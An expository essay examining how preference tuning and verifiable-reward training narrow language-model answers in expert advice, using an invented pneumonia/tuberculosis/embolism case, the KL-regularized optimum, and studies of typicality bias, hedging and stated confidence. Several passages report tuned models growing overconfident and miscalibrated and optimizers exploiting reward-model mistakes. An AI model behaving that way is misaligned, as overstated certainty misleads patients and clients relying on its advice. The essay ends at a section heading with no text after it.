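# Preference tuning and the loss of alternative answers in expert advice

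## How assistants are trained, and three ways an alternative can be lost

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers trained further to act as assistants, and people now ask them questions they might otherwise take to a doctor, a lawyer or an engineer. The further training favours some responses over others, and researchers have repeatedly found that, as a side effect, a model's responses to the same question grow more alike. They call this mode collapse when the responses concentrate on one or a few answers even though others are also acceptable.

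Losing alternative answers is harmless and probably good in arithmetic. Expert advice is harder because the available facts often leave several explanations open, and part of the expert's job is to tell the client which ones. Much of the suspicion about what causes the loss has fallen on preference tuning, the stage of training that uses judgments of which of two responses is better. Whether that suspicion is fair depends on what each stage of training rewards and on which of at least three different events "losing an alternative" refers to.

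### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining. Developers run trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through a neural network, mostly from the web, and adjust it to predict each next token. The network does well to the extent that it gave high probability to the token that in fact came next, so its best course is to match the frequencies in the text. If descriptions of a certain cough lead to "pneumonia" in half the documents and to "tuberculosis" in a third, the best prediction carries both, in roughly those shares. (Frequencies in text are not frequencies in patients. Case reports dwell on rare diseases.)

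The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Post-training follows pretraining, and in most recipes it begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect questions with chosen responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the question's tokens. SFT therefore rewards imitation, and the model will tend to name as many diagnoses as each example response does, whether that is one or five.

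Preference tuning works on whole responses. A judge sees two responses to one question and picks the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score $r$. The usual assumption is that the scores predict the judge's choices like this:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

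A lead of one point means that the judge should pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. The developers then let the language model generate responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from a reference model's, because the reward model only approximates what people want and optimizing hard against it exploits its mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method (DPO) that fits the language model directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Both methods favor responses that judges prefer over other responses, so being true helps a response only to the extent that the judge notices.

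The judge is not always a person, so the term "human preferences" is sometimes inaccurate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, lists preference selection among the tasks of its crowd workers. But for one version of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a fixed heuristic produced 125,000 preference pairs and a pipeline with GPT-4.1 as judge produced another 125,000, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

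The newest common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a response scores 1 if its answer matches a key or passes a test, and 0 otherwise. If the key is "pneumonia", then "pneumonia" scores 1 and "tuberculosis" scores 0, but a response that divides its confidence between the two has no natural score.

Olmo 3 is the best worked example of the whole training sequence because its developers published all of it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then ran SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. They released the model as it stood after each stage, so anyone can compare it just before and just after preference tuning. They also released versions that went straight from the base model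 to RLVR.

Nobody outside the leading companies can trace a habit of their commercial models to a particular stage of training. Lambert notes that the companies do not release full details, and that by 2026 the recipes had grown to many rounds of training, some of which merge a set of specialist models into one. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, developers often skip preference tuning when they train for reasoning with verifiable rewards or for work as agents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes its reasoning models as trained to reason through reinforcement learning, but that description doesn't show how much preference tuning they also received. So when a commercial assistant offers a single diagnosis, blaming preference tuning is a guess, because the habit could have come from the SFT examples or from training against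 an answer key with one answer per question.

### One patient, three losses

An invented case helps distinguish the possible losses. A patient has fever, chest pain and a bloody cough. Based on the findings so far, the probability is 50% for pneumonia, 30% for tuberculosis and 20% for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the patient has exactly one of these three conditions. A clinician would list all three in a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, and revise it as test results came in.

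An assistant given this case can lose the alternatives in three ways. The first is a loss of diversity across samples, where someone asks a hundred times and the assistant answers pneumonia every time. The second is a loss of alternatives within an answer, where a single response names only pneumonia. The third is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. In that case, the response names all three conditions but gives them the wrong weights, say 90%, 7% and 3%.

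These three failures can occur separately, as four invented models show. They are easy to confuse because a model that always replies "pneumonia" and stops shows the first two together and gives no weights to check.

| Model's habit | Diversity across samples | Alternatives within an answer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names one condition per response: pneumonia in 50% of responses, tuberculosis in 30%, embolism in 20% | Kept | Lost | None stated, though the shares across responses are right |
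| Gives the same list every time: 50%, 30%, 20% | Lost | Kept | Right |
| Names all three every time, but puts 90% on pneumonia in some responses and 90% on tuberculosis in others | Kept | Kept | Wrong |
| Replies "pneumonia" every time | Lost | Lost | None stated |

The model with the fixed, correct list has collapsed completely by any measure of variety across samples, yet a patient who asks it once learns everything the evidence supports. The model that names one condition at a time scores well on output diversity, but each patient hears a single diagnosis, with no hint that the next patient with the same symptoms may hear another. Even a patient who asked five times would hear all three conditions only about half the time (51%, if the five draws are independent).

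Wrong weights are harder to spot because the answer still lists every alternative. They can still affect decisions, since a doctor might isolate a patient with a 30% chance of tuberculosis but send home one with a 7% chance. One patient's outcome isn't enough to detect the error. Detecting it requires checking whether, across many patients given a 30% chance of tuberculosis, about three in ten turn out to have it.

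Something close to the fixed list has appeared in real models. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on short questions about contested topics. They drew five responses per question and measured how much their vocabulary overlapped. Average overlap rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, so diversity across samples fell. They then had GPT-4 sort the responses by stance. The base model's responses mostly argued yes or no. The chat model shifted markedly towards responses that presented both sides, and it did so consistently from sample to sample, so individual answers contained more alternatives.

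This is good evidence that the two can move in opposite directions, at least in a model of that generation. It doesn't show whether responses weight the alternatives well. For example, one of the questions is about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a response that treats both sides equally names the alternatives but weights them badly. Contested yes-or-no questions are also quite different from diagnosis, where the alternatives aren't already divided into two sides.

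In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced diversity through the training stages of Olmo 3. They caution that their measures can detect that a model's outputs have narrowed but cannot show which perspectives are missing. A model could keep a wide statistical spread and still drop a viewpoint entirely, or appear to have lost diversity and still keep the viewpoints that matter most.

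### One true answer, or several right ones

The invented patient has one disease. The doctor is uncertain because information is missing, and a good enough test would identify the disease. Other questions have several right answers, and no test would narrow those answers to one.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both kinds with one clinical case. A patient has fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, and the cause may be appendicitis or a kidney stone. Listing both diagnoses expresses doubt about which one is true. To find out, the clinician may order a blood count and a urinalysis. Both tests are appropriate, so listing them gives a correct answer with two parts.

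If a question has only one true answer, an answer's weight is the chance that it is the true one, and the weights cannot add up to more than 100%. If several answers can be right, the weight is instead the chance that the answer is acceptable, so three good answers can each have a weight close to 100%.

A fair amount of expert advice concerns questions with one true answer, such as what disease a patient has, why a pump failed, who wrote an unsigned letter, or whether a borrower will default. Other questions have several acceptable answers, including which tests to choose, how to structure a contract, which design to use to carry a given load, and most questions about how to live with a condition. Many consultations involve both kinds. Whether to start antibiotics tonight depends on how likely each possible diagnosis is and also on what the patient is willing to put up with, where reasonable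 people differ.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types by the kind of variation a user would want. A request for the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer every time. A request to name one Spanish-speaking country has many correct answers, and a request for advice, such as a good Mother's Day gift, calls for different perspectives. Diagnosis from incomplete findings is hard to place in this scheme. It has one true answer, like the first request, but nobody can check that answer when the question is asked, which makes it more like the request for advice. Someone who groups diagnosis with the largest-country question will want the model to give the same answer every time, and will see it as an improvement when the model stops mentioning a possible diagnosis such as tuberculosis.

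Even work aimed at this problem can confuse having several correct answers with being unsure which single answer is correct. Puri and colleagues train models to produce weighted lists, which name several possible answers and give each a probability. Their medical experiments use DDXPlus, a dataset whose target for each patient is a set of plausible conditions, all of which count as correct. The reward pushes each stated probability towards the chance that the condition belongs to that set, so if three conditions clearly belong, the ideal probabilities are 100% each. Yet the sample response they print gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, which add up to 100%, as they would if the patient had exactly one of the three diseases. (The model's reasoning also ranked bronchitis below pneumonia before giving both the same probability, so the response kept the alternatives but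 got their weights wrong.) Both readings of the list are legitimate, but a score computed under one doesn't show how well the model does under the other.

### Errors removed, or alternatives removed

What the evidence has to settle is whether preference tuning removes alternatives that an informed adviser would mention, or mainly removes errors and noise.

Base models produce plenty of noise for tuning to remove. In one sample printed by Lake and colleagues, a base model answers an ordinary question with a block of JSON, a format for computer data. They argue that the apparent loss of diversity comes largely from removing such noise and combining scattered information into one longer response. In their comparison, base-model responses with content missing from the chat model's response tended to be unhelpful. But GPT-4 rated the helpfulness, and because it is itself post-trained, its ratings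 may favor the kind of response that post-training produces.

Karouzos and colleagues split the loss differently, by comparing diversity among all outputs with diversity among the correct ones. They tested mathematics, code and instructions with checkable constraints, and found that the balance between removed errors and real narrowing varied by task. The method suits those tasks because the question contains everything needed to answer it, but it would mislead in diagnosis. If the invented patient turns out to have pneumonia, an answer key marks "tuberculosis" as an error, and a model that stopped mentioning tuberculosis would appear to have improved. Yet on the evidence available at the time, there was a 30% chance that the patient had tuberculosis, and a doctor who left it out would have been careless.

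A fair test therefore needs someone competent to decide which conditions the findings support and how strongly, independently of the model and without relying on the outcome. It also needs to compare the same model just before and just after preference tuning. If embolism appears in a fifth of the responses before tuning and never appears afterwards, either alone or in a list, the tuning has removed an alternative. If embolism instead goes from appearing in a fifth of the short responses to being third on a list that the model now gives every time, the patient has lost nothing, even if the diversity scores fell steeply.

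## Why maximizing a reward concentrates probability on one answer

Preference tuning usually maximizes a known formula, so we can work out the best solution before training. That solution puts most of the probability on the response with the highest reward, often by a huge margin, even when another response scores almost as well. This is a reason to expect less variety across samples after tuning, but a much weaker reason to expect fewer alternatives within one answer.

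### The objective and its optimum

Fix one question. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives response $y$, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the reference model's probability for it, and let $r(y)$ be its reward. The reference is usually the model as it stood when this stage began. RLHF looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

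The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, so a small $\beta$ means a weak penalty. Some papers, such as *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), use $\beta$ for the inverse, so a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty.

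To find the maximum, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

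The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. So the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$, which is the reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. DPO has the same optimum.

For any two responses, $Z$ cancels:

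$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Only the gap between the rewards matters, and only relative to $\beta$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

Take the invented patient with fever, chest pain and a bloody cough. Suppose the model names one condition per response: pneumonia in 50% of responses, tuberculosis in 30% and embolism in 20%. Give those responses rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. The multipliers are then $e^{10}$, $e^8$ and $e^7$, or about 22,026, 2,981 and 1,097. Multiplying by the starting shares gives 11,013, 894 and 219, and dividing each by their total gives about 91%, 7% and 2%. Other values of $\beta$ give very different results from the same rewards:

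| $\beta$ | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 27% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | about 1 in 800 million | about 1 in 27 trillion |

A perfect answer key would produce the same gaps between rewards. Among patients with exactly these findings, "pneumonia" matches the key 50% of the time, "tuberculosis" 30% and "embolism" 20%, so their average rewards under RLVR are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The gaps are therefore still 0.2 and 0.3, and the optimum is still 91/7/2. The optimum differs from the correct shares even though the model started with them and the key contained no mistakes. This is sensible if the model gets one guess and only a correct guess counts, because the best policy is then to name the most likely disease every time.

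The optimum gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce, but that probability can be too small to matter in practice. A patient will almost certainly never see a diagnosis that appears once in 800 million responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the probability never reaches zero and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, but the guarantee is weak.

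### From a narrow majority to near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this optimum does when judges disagree. If a share $p$ of judges prefer A to B, the reward gap that best predicts their choices is $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting that gap into the ratio above gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

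Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often, and 60% of judges prefer A, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in its favor. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds at the optimum are 1.5 raised to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so A makes up about 98% of outputs. If 80% of judges prefer A, its share rises to 99.9999%. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which means exponents between 10 and 100.

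The information about the disagreement survives the first step of RLHF. A reward gap of 0.41 encodes a 60/40 split exactly, and anyone with the reward model could recover the split from it. The loss comes in the next step, where the gap counts as extra quality that the model collects each time it says A instead of B. Every switch from B to A raises the average reward, and only the KL penalty pushes back. Nothing in the objective rewards the model for producing A and B in the proportions that judges chose them. (With an even start and $\beta = 1$ the proportions do match, because the exponent is then one.)

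This concentration happens even if the judges are unbiased and well informed. A large panel of doctors might each pick the response they consider best for the invented patient and split 50/30/20, exactly as the evidence warrants. Slocum and colleagues also prove a version of their result for more than two responses, in which each response's share of first choices replaces $p$ and the optimum raises that share to the power $1/\beta$. If the model also starts at 50/30/20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, pneumonia ends up with about 99.6% and tuberculosis with about 0.4%.

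There is some direct evidence of this kind of overconfidence. Slocum and colleagues applied DPO to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had been through SFT, and its calibration on two multiple-choice tests became significantly worse. They measured calibration from the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. Those probabilities are how often each letter would appear if the answer were sampled many times, so the result doesn't show what confidence level the model would output if asked for one.

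Amplifying a majority can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues used a preference dataset for their chat experiments in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite work attributing much of this disagreement to random noise. When disagreement is noise, siding with the majority cancels mistakes. If 40% of doctors chose tuberculosis because they misread the chart, a tuned model should ignore them. But if they chose it because the findings fit tuberculosis, ignoring them loses a plausible diagnosis. The reward gap is 0.41 in both cases, so the optimization treats them the same way.

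### A preference for familiar text

So far, responses of equal merit have had equal rewards and kept their original proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that real preference data doesn't work like that, because raters favor text that is familiar, fluent and predictable. They call this typicality bias, and they measure how typical a response is by the log-probability that a base model gives it. The reward becomes

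$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus a noise term that is the same for every response to a question and so cancels. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real merit and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, the optimum is now

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

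When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the reference distribution raised to a power greater than one. This shifts probability from rare responses to common ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can contain the bias, so collecting more preferences wouldn't help.

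To estimate $\alpha$, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for a response's correctness and its overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the response with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its typicality relative to the other response increased from one standard deviation below the mean to one above.

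That is good evidence that typical text gets higher ratings, but weaker evidence that raters reward typicality for its own sake. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. This problem is greater for a second check in *Verbalized Sampling*, which did not control for quality. Across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. The check does suggest that the tendency isn't limited to human raters, since one of the datasets consists of GPT-4's judgments and its figures fell in the same range.

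Putting 0.57 into the formula with $\beta = 0.1$ gives an exponent of 6.7. If the invented patient's three diagnoses were equally good answers, this exponent would turn 50/30/20 into roughly 97/3/0.2. But it applies only to answers one token long, because the team fitted $\alpha$ to the *average* log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If each response is 100 tokens long and their total probabilities are still in the ratio 50/30/20, the differences in average log-probability, and therefore in extra reward, are a hundredth as large. The exponent falls to about 1.06, and the result is 51/30/19.

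Typicality bias can still have a large effect when long responses differ in style throughout. With the first base model, a response whose average log-probability was one standard deviation higher had 1.42 times the odds of winning. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum raises that factor to the tenth power, which multiplies the more typical response's probability relative to the other by about 33, on top of any advantage it had in the reference model. The bias therefore probably narrows the wording of long advice more than the range of diagnoses, unless a rare diagnosis also comes with unfamiliar wording.

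### A target that is already collapsed

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimization target causes the loss of diversity, rather than poor optimization such as too little exploration or the wrong kind of penalty. Maximizing $J$ is the same as moving the model towards $\pi^*$, and under common settings $\pi^*$ is itself concentrated on one kind of response. More computing power or a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to that target.

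One such setting is a weak penalty combined with slightly different rewards. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely before tuning.

Another case is RLVR on questions where several answers pass. Equal rewards leave the ratio between two answers where the reference model had it, whatever $\beta$ is. If the reference produces one right answer a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimum, even with a weaker penalty. This is a milder problem than the paper's title suggests, because the optimum keeps an existing imbalance without adding to it. If an answer key accepted all three of the patient's diagnoses, their 50/30/20 split would stay the same.

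Swapping the two distributions inside the KL penalty changes the optimum, but can still concentrate probability on one answer. Some developers have tried this "forward" version because they believed it makes the model cover every good answer. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the invented patient with the original rewards, the probabilities are about 83% for pneumonia and 12% for tuberculosis when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 98% and 1.5% when $\beta$ is 0.01. Even 1.5% is far higher than the one in 800 million that tuberculosis gets under the usual penalty.

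Their own correction changes the rewards. It sets a threshold for good responses, finds the one with the highest probability under the reference model, and gives every other good response just enough reward to make it equally probable after tuning. For the invented patient, this means raising tuberculosis from 0.8 to about 1.05 and embolism from 0.7 to about 1.09, after which each diagnosis gets a third of the probability. This suits questions with several acceptable answers, but for a diagnosis it would replace one error with another, because the model would give a disease with a 20% chance as often as one with a 50% chance.

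One of their experiments shows more collapse than the formula predicts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random and gave full reward for either. The optimal policy would keep the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, but all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start. Something in the course of training must therefore contribute to the collapse.

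### How common answers pull ahead during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve the KL penalty. They consider a model that simply maximizes its average reward, also called expected return, in small steps. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of answer $i$, and let $a_i$ be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average. Then

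$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The model learns only from the answers it samples, and it samples likely answers more often, so the push that training gives each answer is its advantage multiplied by its probability.

Suppose an answer key accepts both pneumonia and tuberculosis for the invented patient and rejects embolism. The average reward at the start is 0.8, so both accepted answers have an advantage of 0.2. The push is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for pneumonia and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for tuberculosis. Pneumonia's probability therefore grows faster, which increases its push further. By the time embolism has fallen to 1%, the equation gives about 78% pneumonia and 21% tuberculosis. The ratio of pneumonia to tuberculosis has risen from under 2:1 to nearly 4:1, even though both answers received the same reward throughout.

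For equal rewards, Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable and saying that regularization only opposes it. In the example, the advantage of the accepted answers equals the share of wrong answers that remain, so the push toward them weakens as the errors disappear. Adding a KL penalty also changes the objective, and the new optimum restores the original ratio. But most of the runs with 1 and 2 collapsed despite a penalty, so a weak one may not be enough to undo the drift in practice.

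They propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. This cancels the advantage of common answers, so the model settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. With an answer key, the average rewards for the invented patient are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the model would settle at 50/30/20, which is what the evidence supports. The method works less well with a reward model trained on preferences, because only the differences between such rewards are meaningful. Adding 9 to every reward is harmless under the standard objective, but under inverse probability scaling it would change rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 to 10.0, 9.8 and 9.7, giving the three answers nearly equal probabilities.

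The practical version samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses an answer's frequency in the group as its probability. Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the evidence and the full list is known. Across repeated samples, it found 44% of the valid hypotheses on causal graphs, compared with 16% for the ordinary method. The figures were 90% and 32% on three-dimensional structures, and 61% and 9.5% on logical rules. These are large gains on a task that resembles diagnosis. However, all valid hypotheses count equally in the puzzles, so the results don't show how well the method weights answers that differ in probability. The method is also sensitive to its settings. With groups of four responses, it found only 18% of the valid hypotheses on causal graphs, because four samples give a poor estimate of an answer's frequency.

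### From the optimum to real models

Most of these results describe where training would end if it ran to completion and the model could set its probabilities for each question freely. Real training stops early, and the same network sets the probabilities for every question. GX-Chen and colleagues also ran ordinary reinforcement learning on a small chat model with creative prompts. The average number of distinct kinds of response per prompt fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and to 3.88 with another, and both changes are well within the margin of error. The model may have already lost much of its variety in earlier training, but the drop measured here is nowhere near a factor of $10^{43}$.

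Stopping early doesn't reliably prevent collapse either. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favor one side of questions about cultural values, such as individual choice versus duty to the group, and tested them during training. The favored side became more dominant with more training steps and with a weaker KL penalty, as the formula predicts. With SFT, which uses no reward, models chose the favored side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. However, every training example in the main experiments favored the same side, so we can't tell from these results how quickly a 60/40 split would turn into near-certainty.

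The formulas also don't specify what a response contains, so whether strong optimization preserves the alternatives can depend on how judges score a response that lists them. Suppose that 1% of the model's responses to the invented patient list all three conditions with their probabilities, while the rest name one condition each in the usual 50/30/20 proportions. If the list earns a reward of 1.2, against 1.0 for "pneumonia" alone, it makes up 12% of responses at $\beta = 0.1$, 52% at $\beta = 0.05$ and practically all of them at $\beta = 0.01$. The model has then collapsed onto a single response, but practically every patient still hears about tuberculosis because that response includes it. If the list earns 0.9 instead, it falls to about one response in a million at $\beta = 0.01$, and almost no patient hears the alternatives.

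## How raters and reward models score hedged answers

How raters and reward models score a response that admits doubt matters because a small difference in score can decide whether a model still lists alternatives after tuning.

A response can admit doubt with a vague hedge or by naming an alternative. "It's probably pneumonia, but it may be something else" lowers the reader's confidence and gives them nothing to act on. If the response says "it may be tuberculosis" instead, a doctor can isolate the patient and order a sputum test. Nearly all the experiments have tested vague hedges, which did badly, and it's unclear how far that result applies to named alternatives.

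### From the rater's choice to the model's wording

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied hedges at every stage of the pipeline, using models available to the public in 2023. They sorted wording into three kinds: plain statements, which have no marker of certainty ("It's Nouakchott"); strengtheners, which add confidence ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott"); and weakeners, which add doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott").

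In four preference datasets behind an open reward model, weakeners (markers of doubt) appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners (markers of certainty) were also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%, and plain text tended to be preferred to strengthened text in direct comparisons. So the raters penalized doubt but did not favor added certainty.

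The difference is small, and raters may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were often worse. When the team tested models on multiple-choice questions, answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%. A rater who knew the subject and ignored the wording would therefore still reject more hedged responses. Counting markers can't show whether raters disliked the hedging or the answers themselves.

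The reward model preferred plain answers much more strongly than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of a response, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the formula that links scores to choices, the 5.9-point gap between plain openings and weakeners means that a judge should pick the plain version about 99.7% of the time. Raters had chosen about 47% of the hedged responses in the datasets, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.12 points. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.12 cuts the odds of a hedged response to about a third at the optimum, while a gap of 5.9 cuts them by a factor of more than $10^{25}$.

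That comparison is loose, because an opening with no answer after it is nothing like the responses the reward model was trained on. But something similar happens with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that preference data slightly favor longer responses and that RLHF greatly amplifies this preference.

In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF version produced more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models, but the chat models had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The GPT-3 comparison is therefore better evidence about preference tuning, though outsiders may not know everything that separated the versions.

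The team also put 284 exam questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, using 49 different prompts. When the prompt only asked the question, at most 5% of responses contained any marker. Prompts that asked for a level of certainty raised this to 65%, but six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners, and 47% of the answers with strengtheners were wrong. These rates describe models that are now obsolete.

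The experiment's findings about readers may have aged less. Twenty-five participants saw questions about obscure capitals, each with the opening of an imaginary assistant's reply, and decided whether to rely on the assistant or look up the answer later. They relied on openings that expressed certainty 89% of the time, plain ones 86% and ones that expressed uncertainty about 10%. They treated a plain answer almost the same as a confident one. If the same holds for diagnosis, readers will take a response that names only pneumonia as confident, whatever probability the model gave it.

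In a second experiment, new groups played 50 rounds with feedback, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When Marvin's wording matched its accuracy, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and made the right decision only 86% of the time in the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again. A third group, which instead saw five needlessly hedged right answers, recovered to 98%. Overconfidence therefore harmed later decisions more than excessive doubt did, at least in this game.

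The groups were small and all participants were in the United States. Hedging also differs between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 59% of GPT-4o's confidence markers in Japanese weakened the claim, while 80% of those in Mandarin strengthened it.

### Confidence given as a number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison, which the counts of markers couldn't provide. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models in which one response in each pair is known to be better. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached random confidence scores to the responses, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

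When two copies of the same response differed only in the stated confidence number, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high number, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its pair. When the worse response had a high number and the better response had a low one, the models preferred the worse response far more often than they did without numbers.

They also compared two language models before and after preference tuning, one tuned with RLHF and the other with DPO. Before tuning, the models' stated confidence on a set of common-sense questions was spread across the scale, and afterwards it clustered near the top. In the team's own training runs, ordinary RLHF generally raised accuracy but made calibration worse.

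They proposed two remedies. The first retrains the reward model on the same kind of altered data, so that high confidence raises the score of a better response and lowers the score of a worse one. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school mathematics problems, this reduced calibration error by 6.44 points compared with ordinary RLHF and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The second remedy leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores the rest, and then calculates the reward as

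$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average gains another point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states none. For a response one point below average, the signs are reversed.

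Both remedies improved calibration without an answer key, but they use the reward model's scores in place of the truth, so a plausible wrong answer can still earn a bonus for confidence. The second formula is also a problem for weighted lists because its bonus rises linearly with $s$. A model that predicts an above-average score always does best by claiming 10 out of 10, so the formula gives it no incentive to put 50% on pneumonia.

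### Newer reward models and language-model judges

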